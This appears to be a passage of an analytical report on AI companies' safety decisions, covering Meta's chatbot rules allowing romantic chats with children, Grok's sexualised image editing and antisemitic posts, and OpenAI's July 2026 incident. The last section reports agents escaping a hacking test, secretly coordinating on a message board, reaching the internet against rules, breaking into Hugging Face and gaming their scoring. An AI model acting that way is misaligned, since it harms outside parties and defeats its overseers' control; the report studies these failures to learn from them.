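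The evidence that misbehaviour can stop a launch is better for problems other than flattery. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits. The test for flattery would be an update that users liked but OpenAI held back because its experts didn't. The Times describes no such case in the six months after the promise, though outsiders would rarely hear about a version that OpenAI quietly dropped.

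## Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had written rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The news agency Reuters revealed this in August 2025, after reviewing an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". By contrast, OpenAI's published rules discouraged the flattery that GPT-4o produced.

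### What the document allowed

The standards told Meta's staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quotes a rule allowing a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also comment on a child's attractiveness, and one example involved an eight-year-old. However, the rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

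Other passages let chatbots write demeaning statements about racial groups, or false stories about real people if they added a disclaimer that the stories were untrue. The document noted that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the new version.

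### What safety staff advised

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect minors on its platforms. A few weeks later, in early 2024, Meta released AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. The companions became part of the lawsuit, and in January 2026 the court made public internal messages about them. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters article published by DZRH News, describes the messages.

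Two of Meta's safety leaders objected to letting adults have romantic chats with characters under 18. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have accepted this. In a message that February, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults shouldn't be able to use underage characters for romance.

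Staff who wanted to restrict what minors themselves could do had less success. Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens", according to the same message, which left open whether older teenagers could have them. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and non-censorship. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One said that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach was unwise and worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

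The state's filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. An employee who says "Mark decided" may be repeating a manager's convenient claim. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and correctly pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. That doesn't answer the complaint about parental controls.

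In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, and chatbots that engaged in sexual roleplay with users of any age. Both went beyond what Zuckerberg had reportedly approved, so at least part of the problem was poor enforcement.

### Were the passages a mistake?

Stone's explanation could be true. People who approve 200 pages of examples can easily miss a few, and a lawyer might read only the parts with obvious legal risk. Stone also said that Meta's policies for its AI characters already banned sexual roleplay between adults and minors.

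But the passages don't look accidental. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the document had a whole section on chats with users who describe themselves as children. The limit at age 13 suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Elsewhere, the document had separate entries for three slightly different requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift.

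The March 2024 messages are more damaging to Stone's explanation. If staff were building romance chatbots for under-18s, a rule that allowed romantic conversations with minors would have matched the plan. But Reuters doesn't say when Meta wrote the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule or the plan came first.

The approvals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a signature doesn't prove that someone read every page. Either the reviewers read the section on children and accepted it, or Meta's approval process let through rules about children that nobody had checked, which is the fault of whoever ran that process. Error is a believable explanation for the wording of an example or two, but not for a whole section. Senator Edward Markey was also unconvinced by Meta's explanation. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, he called the episode "inexplicable" and again urged the company to keep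 minors away from its chatbots.

### A filter that enforces a bad rule

A filter needs a rule defining what to block and a method of recognising it. Engineers can measure only how well the method follows the rule. Suppose chatbots write 1,000 romantic messages to users who say they are children, and the company's rules permit 900 of them. The filter blocks 98 of the 100 forbidden messages and, by mistake, 10 of the permitted ones. The table compares these results with the filter's results under rules that forbid all 1,000.

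| | Rules permit 900 | Rules permit none |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the filter should block | 100 | 1,000 |
| Messages it blocks | 108 | 108 |
| Messages it handles correctly | 988 | 108 |
| Messages that reach children | 892 | 892 |

The filter does the same thing in both columns, but it is 98.8% accurate under one set of rules and 10.8% accurate under the other. Under the permissive rules, a perfect filter would be slightly worse for the children than this one, because it would let through all 900 permitted messages. Fine-tuning has the same limitation. If contractors follow the rules when they rate a model's answers, they mark the permitted romantic answers as acceptable, and the model learns to give them.

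The filter and the training worked as the company had specified, so this was not an engineering failure. MCAS on the 737 MAX also worked as specified, but nobody at Boeing wanted what it did, whereas Meta's rules described the romantic conversations themselves as acceptable.

Meta's chatbots have also failed in a more familiar way, by breaking the company's content policies. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor who testified for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which they did so up to 67% of the time. *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot* gives details from a report dated 6 June 2025. The system failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta said it halted the product's release because of the results, which was the right decision. However, such tests count only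 rule violations. If the testers worked from the Content Risk Standards, a permitted romantic conversation with a child would have counted as a pass.

One way to tell a failure of enforcement from a bad policy is to ask what would have to change to fix the problem. Engineers could have removed the underage characters without changing Zuckerberg's reported instructions, so those characters were a failure of enforcement. The "sensual" conversations were the result of a bad policy, because Meta had to rewrite its rule before anyone could stop them. A company can also set policy through a product's settings instead of a written rule, as xAI did when it chose permissive settings for its chatbot Grok.

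The people who build a filter usually can't overrule its specification, and no improvement to the filter would have corrected Meta's specification. But a bad policy isn't always the chief executive's doing. Writing the specification is arguably part of engineering, and Meta's engineering staff were among those who approved the standards.

Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of failure they are seeing, because companies keep these rules confidential. Simon Willison (2025), writing about the leak in *15th August 2025*, called such documents some of the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished companies were more open about these decisions.

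### Verdicts and changes by late 2026

The Reuters report soon prompted Senator Josh Hawley to open an investigation, according to The Guardian's *Meta Faces Backlash Over AI Policy Allowing 'Sensual' Conversations with Children* (2025). In October 2025 Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters. The following January it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until an updated version was ready, as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) says the suspension was worldwide and coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. By April 2026 Meta was also planning to let parents see what their children discuss with its AI.

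Meta fought the New Mexico case to a judgment instead of settling. In March 2026 a jury found that it had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. The verdict wasn't specifically about chatbots.

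In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor.

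Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He found such misuse entirely foreseeable. This reasoning is arguably too lenient toward Meta, because under the Content Risk Standards, which the ruling doesn't mention, a child could have had a romantic conversation without misusing the chatbot.

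Meta had also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided this defence by suing over Meta's own conduct in designing its products, and the judge agreed. The law is also harder for companies to use as a defence for chatbots, because the answers come from the company's product rather than from another person. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the legal questions were unsettled, but producing troubling material is clearly different, morally and technically, from letting a user post it.

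It is unclear how much the order will change. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) points out that it covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta said it would appeal. Meta's obligations under the order last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The two penalties total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, based on the figure of about $60 billion in WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

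The order also creates an engineering problem, because Meta's chatbots can refuse romance with minors only if Meta can identify which users are minors. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but accepted that it is difficult for users around 13, partly because a federal privacy law limits what Meta may collect from younger children. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise. The policy is now strict, at least in one state, but the technology for enforcing it may be weaker.

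Other states are still suing Meta over harm to children, though mostly over social media in general. A trial in Tennessee began in July 2026, and 29 states have brought a joint case in federal court in California. In November a Florida appeals court refused to stop the state's lawsuit (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*).

### Applying the three-part test

The decision to give teenagers romantic companions without parental controls meets the first two conditions of the test. Safety staff had pushed for a way to turn the chatbots off, and leaders of the AI group must have known this because they refused the request. Clegg's email was also a warning, although Reuters doesn't give its date. Meta later showed that the alternatives were feasible by announcing parental controls and then removing teenagers' access altogether. This holds whether or not Zuckerberg made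 the decision himself, because someone with the authority to refuse the request did so.

Blocking accounts registered to teenagers would have prevented many of the sexualised conversations, though not those with children who had lied about their age. If such conversations with a child count as harm in themselves, as they reasonably do, this was a decision-level failure. There is much less evidence that the chatbots caused lasting injury, so it is less clear whether blocking these accounts would have prevented any. The court heard detailed statistics on depression, anxiety and suicide risk, but they concerned social media as a whole. Its only finding of fact about chatbots rests on one expert's testimony about how people can misuse them and the dangers to minors.

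The approval of the written rules is harder to judge. The passages were easy to delete, and Meta did so within weeks of Reuters' questions. But deleting a rule doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the deletion would have helped only if Meta had also retrained the chatbots or added a filter. It is also unclear whether anyone warned the reviewers about these passages. If nobody did, the approval doesn't meet the first condition, and the case against Meta rests on the earlier decision to release the companions over its safety staff's objections.

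## Image editing by xAI's Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Within days, people were using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. When someone replied to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", Grok would post the altered picture underneath, where she and everyone else could see it. Some of the pictures showed children. Unlike Meta's written permissive policy, xAI's was visible mainly in the requests Grok fulfilled.

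### From the edit button to the restrictions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists report that Grok removes women's clothes in photographs on X |
| Late December | X adds the "edit image" button |
| 28 December | Grok posts a sexualised picture of two girls who look between 12 and 16 |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report Grok's pictures to prosecutors |
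| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8–9 January | X stops the Grok account from making pictures for users who don't pay |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, and X says the Grok account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing for anyone |

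The limit to paying users did not stop all free use. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures on X itself through the edit button. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reports that lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective".

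xAI said very little at first. A post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes, looked like an official admission. So did an apology for the picture of the two girls. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for one, and that xAI itself had not commented. Journalists who contacted the company got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team then blamed users. Salvaggio (2026) quotes its warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

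### How many pictures Grok made

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of sampled pictures showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours on 5–6 January | 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour |
| *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women |

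AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and analysed about 20,000 pictures, so its percentages are shares of a sample and don't show how many such pictures Grok made in total. "Minimal attire" would also cover a woman who asked for a beach picture of herself. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the pictures as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and most of those roughly 400 pictures weren't sexualised. The researchers described 30 as showing young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

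Oh measured a single day near the height of the trend. Her rate comes to about 160,000 pictures a day, while the nine-day estimate reported in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* comes to 200,000. The definitions differ, but the agreement suggests the scale is about right. The figures for children are less certain. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH extrapolated that number from a sample, so "at least" is too strong, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition.

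The Decoder dates the flood of images to Musk's bikini post on 31 December. Grok had posted the picture of the two girls three days earlier, so Musk didn't start the trend, though he may well have made it bigger.

### What is known about Musk and the safety staff

Several accounts, of widely varying quality, blame Musk for Grok's permissiveness. The strongest is The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation based on documents and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. It reports that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make potentially illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people described those warnings, and two said that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. ForkLog, summarising the same investigation, adds that Musk demanded a more popular chatbot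 and introduced a new performance measure, "user activity seconds".

CNN reported that Musk was "really unhappy" about "over-censoring", based on an anonymous source's account of a private meeting. The blog flyingpenguin repeats CNN's claim. According to The Decoder, a former employee, also anonymous, told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

Musk's remarks are consistent with these accounts but don't prove them. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 14 January he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, which doesn't address complaints about images of children in bikinis or transparent clothes. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that in February he told employees "what matters is velocity and acceleration", though he was talking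 about the company in general.

The departures of safety staff are weaker evidence. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, another blog post, names three people in senior safety roles who left in the weeks before the scandal, but none of them gave a reason. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems. Bloomberg doesn't link his complaints to image editing in particular.

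### Rival companies and X's own restrictions

If other companies with similar technology refused these requests, xAI could probably have refused them too. heise online's *Media report*, citing the *Washington Post*, says that OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen people working on safety, and that the largest AI companies typically had strict rules for creating or editing images. Such rules don't prove that a tool refuses in practice, as Meta's experience with its chatbots shows. Rivals have also released products before their safeguards were ready. OpenAI, for example, added guardrails to its video generator Sora after launch, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*.

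X's behaviour is better evidence that a safeguard was available. It announced a ban on using Grok to undress real people in images nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. By 13–14 January, the share of sampled pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

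Most of that drop must have come on or before the day of the announcement. Charging users would reduce the number of pictures, but it wouldn't obviously change what they showed, unless paying users had very different tastes. X had therefore probably started filtering requests before announcing it. If that's right, its engineers had a fairly effective filter working less than two weeks after the first contact with regulators, and perhaps much sooner.

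Regulators' threats to block the service seem to have contributed to the safety changes, though X was also getting terrible press. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safety measures, and the Philippines, which had blocked Grok a week earlier, restored it after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

### How the new limits leaked

People kept finding ways to make these pictures, but many of the gaps came from choices about what the ban covered, not from filter failures. X had promised to stop "the Grok account" from editing real people into revealing clothing, in a statement quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. That wording covers the account that answers posts on X, but not Grok's website or app, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images. X also said it would block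 some pictures only in places where they were illegal.

Other failures, however, point to a technical limit. TechSpot cites reports that the new restriction was easy to bypass even where it applied. These requests are hard to filter because people can word them in many ways. A filter that blocks the word "bikini" will miss a request for "something she'd wear at the pool", and a stricter one may block a shop's swimwear advertisement.

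PBS reported in the week of X's announcement that Grok was still creating sexualised images of people without their consent. People were still using it to make sexual deepfakes five months later, in June 2026.

### Applying the three-part test

The decision to launch the edit button probably meets the test. If the *Washington Post*'s sources are right, safety staff had warned management about exactly this harm. Press reports from May 2025, which don't depend on anonymous sources, described the same behaviour seven months before the launch. It is less clear which executives received the internal warnings. xAI could have launched the button with the limits it added in January, and the fall in AI Forensics' figures suggests those limits would have prevented many of the pictures.

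Leaving the feature running in early January was a much clearer failure of decision-making. By 2 January the people in charge could not plausibly have missed the problem, and they needed no new technology to switch off the button. If Oh's rate held for the six days until X's first restriction, Grok made nearly a million more sexualised pictures. A filter that cut that number by four fifths, roughly the later fall in the share of pictures that were sexualised, would have prevented about 770,000 of them. This estimate is crude, but even a tenth of that number would involve many people.

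Competition is a poor excuse in this case, even though users might have gone to other "nudifying" services. Oh found that Grok was producing 84 times as many of these pictures as the five largest deepfake websites combined. Those sites also don't post the result under the victim's own photograph.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had loosened Grok's restraints before, with bad results. In early July 2025 it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to say that Grok shouldn't shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction and took down posts. In its apology, the company blamed a separate update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one not to fear offending politically correct people.

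On either explanation, the model was following instructions that people at xAI had written. eWeek notes that Musk had also intervened publicly to make Grok "less woke", so the direction of the change was deliberate. Another unreviewed change had gone wrong in February. Fortune (2025) reports that an employee, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed that change after users noticed it.

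The July episode meets the second and third conditions of the three-part test. xAI could have tried the instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before using them in public, which would probably have revealed the problem. Whether the episode meets the first condition is doubtful, because the February incident was a warning about careless changes but not about antisemitism, and there is no good evidence that anyone predicted what Grok would write. By December xAI had less excuse, because it had seen how quickly a permissive setting could go wrong on a public network.

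### Investigations by late 2026

Nearly a year after the first complaints, the main British and European investigations had produced no decision on Grok's pictures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the case is still open but now covers only illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British online safety law covers only some chatbots, depending partly on whether users can interact with each other. Ofcom may therefore find it harder to act against the separate Grok app than against X. A data protection investigation by the UK's Information Commissioner was also still open at the end of October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One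 Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

The European Commission opened its own case in January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the site, as EU law requires for features that could greatly change a platform's risks. Vergnolle found in December that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission concludes that X should have assessed Grok, the lack of a warning in X's own reports would be a weak defence. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches.

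French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general urged xAI in January to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, as did the city of Baltimore. California's investigation had apparently produced no public result by early December. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

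## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. These agents took passwords and private code, although nobody had asked them to attack the site. OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. The agents were in use only inside the company.

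OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives dates for the agents' actions and the staff's responses. It is the company's own account and rarely identifies who made a decision, but it has enough detail to apply the three-part test at each stage.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other messages on a shared server during training | No response recorded |
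| Around 26 May | Got onto the internet against OpenAI's rules | A team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Got onto the internet again | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response recorded |
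| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | Responders stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its own customers' data.

### Testing without the usual monitoring

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. That is a good reason to switch off the filters, but not to leave out monitoring, which doesn't lower scores.

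OpenAI already had some monitoring of this kind. It used models to read the written reasoning of other models, but mainly for agents that write code for its staff, not for research runs like this one. It also offers customers "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI later tested auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company also says the reasoning monitor it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, and the tools it had in the spring might have done worse.

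Customers' versions of the models also come with standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers get made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Even that might not have been enough to prevent an attack, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For example, if 30,000 agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, about 30 would start one. If the instructions and software cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one did, and others could then join in.

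Two employees had warned executives months earlier, according to a *New York Times* report republished by DT Next. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

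Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". His statement contradicts the employees in general terms but doesn't address their emails. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the emails, so this warning is better documented than the ones at xAI. Employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. The *Times* doesn't say which executives answered the emails.

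If this account is right, testing without proper monitoring was a bad decision by executives. Employees had identified the missing safeguard, although they apparently didn't predict an attack on another company. OpenAI already monitored its coding agents, so it could have monitored these tests as well. The executives were probably right that more caution would slow them down, since OpenAI says that securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays". But monitoring would probably have made a difference, provided that somebody acted on the alarms.

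### The warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training in May, when OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note on a shared server, asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to get onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the internet access.

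This was a specific warning that the models could get past a barrier OpenAI relied on. Staff could have closed the route and told the people responsible for security, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone deciding what to do about it. The team may have reported the problem and received no answer, or may have thought it was an ordinary bug.

It's hard to know whether acting in May would have protected Hugging Face. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw, so closing the first route wouldn't have stopped them directly. But OpenAI had trained the research model that led the attack while the message board and the internet route were open, and in July agents running that model set up a new board. With less practice in training, they might not have set one up.

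On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

This time a responder made the decision. The advice looks bad now, but it is easy to mistake an alarm about hacking during a hacking test for a sign that the test is working. In August, OpenAI promised to define who could stop a run for this kind of misbehaviour and on what grounds, which suggests that it had not clearly settled either before. If so, executives share the blame for leaving the on-call staff to work it out.

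Stopping the run would probably have prevented the outage on 4 July, which the agents caused by overloading the server. It is less likely to have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. When staff discovered the takeover a week later, they restarted hacking tests within two days, and they might have done the same after stopping the run in June.

### The restart on 7 July

On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, removed the login that new research runs would have shared, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got onto the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

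Restarting the tests was the clearest failure of decision-making in the sequence. Agents in the same test had just broken through OpenAI's controls using a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI could have kept the test off until it understood what had happened, or run it without the shared server. It took similar steps on 20 July, when it blocked ExploitGym and sharply reduced network access in a single day. The attack came from runs launched on or after 7 July, so waiting would almost certainly have prevented it, at least for a while.

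In the staff's defence, they had fixed the flaw they knew about, and the agents then found another unknown one. But the agents had just found one unknown flaw in that software, so it was foreseeable that they would find a second.

OpenAI doesn't say who restarted the tests, but it says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Similarly, Arnold Aldrich at NASA never heard about Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger. Even without knowing about the board, the leaders had good reason to delay the restart if they knew about the takeover of the server. If no leader considered whether the restart was safe, the fault lies partly with whoever designed a process that didn't require them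 to.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, thinks the company's whole way of working is at fault. He resigned and explained why in an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argues that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

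Robinson's description of iterative deployment fits the restart well, because staff repaired a known fault and carried on. The term usually refers to public releases, though, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in enough overlapping protections that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he also wants new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

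The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI paused some training after the attack, but not after the takeover on 26 June. One could also object that people in nuclear power and aviation learned much of what they know through trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those lessons came from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown.

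### From the escape to the alert

Between 8 and 19 July, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to decide. In that time, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They got from a single Hugging Face server to administrator control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so an alarm even a day late could have been useless.

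Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's staff didn't receive an alert until 19 July, when agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen passwords.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. An earlier stop couldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days before. It might have protected some of OpenAI's own systems, since the agents gained further access during those hours.

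Nobody at OpenAI seems to have received a warning about the attack while it was under way, so the staff on duty between 11 and 13 July don't meet the first condition of the test. As with Uber's lack of a safety division, the missing warning was partly a result of earlier choices, because OpenAI had decided not to monitor these runs as it monitored its coding agents.

### Had training rewarded this behaviour?

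Another explanation is that the agents were doing what their training had rewarded, in which case better training would have mattered more than better decisions about monitoring or restarting tests. OpenAI found a good deal of evidence for this when it reviewed its training records after the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result.

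Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both are useful in legitimate work, but they made it harder to contain a group of agents looking for ways to cheat.

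The test made cheating tempting. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible because the flaw involved couldn't be turned into an attack. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping all 198 might have prevented much of the trouble, but a test of a model's maximum ability needs some tasks that no model has solved yet. Before the attack, it wouldn't have been easy to tell which of the unsolved tasks were impossible and which were only very hard.

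The fullest outside account of the agents' motives comes from two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents on the message board had usually started looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce answers that would pass. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool the program. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked, which would mean they could have cheated without the attack.

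This investigation can't settle how much training contributed, because the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response were outside its scope. The evidence about training so far comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

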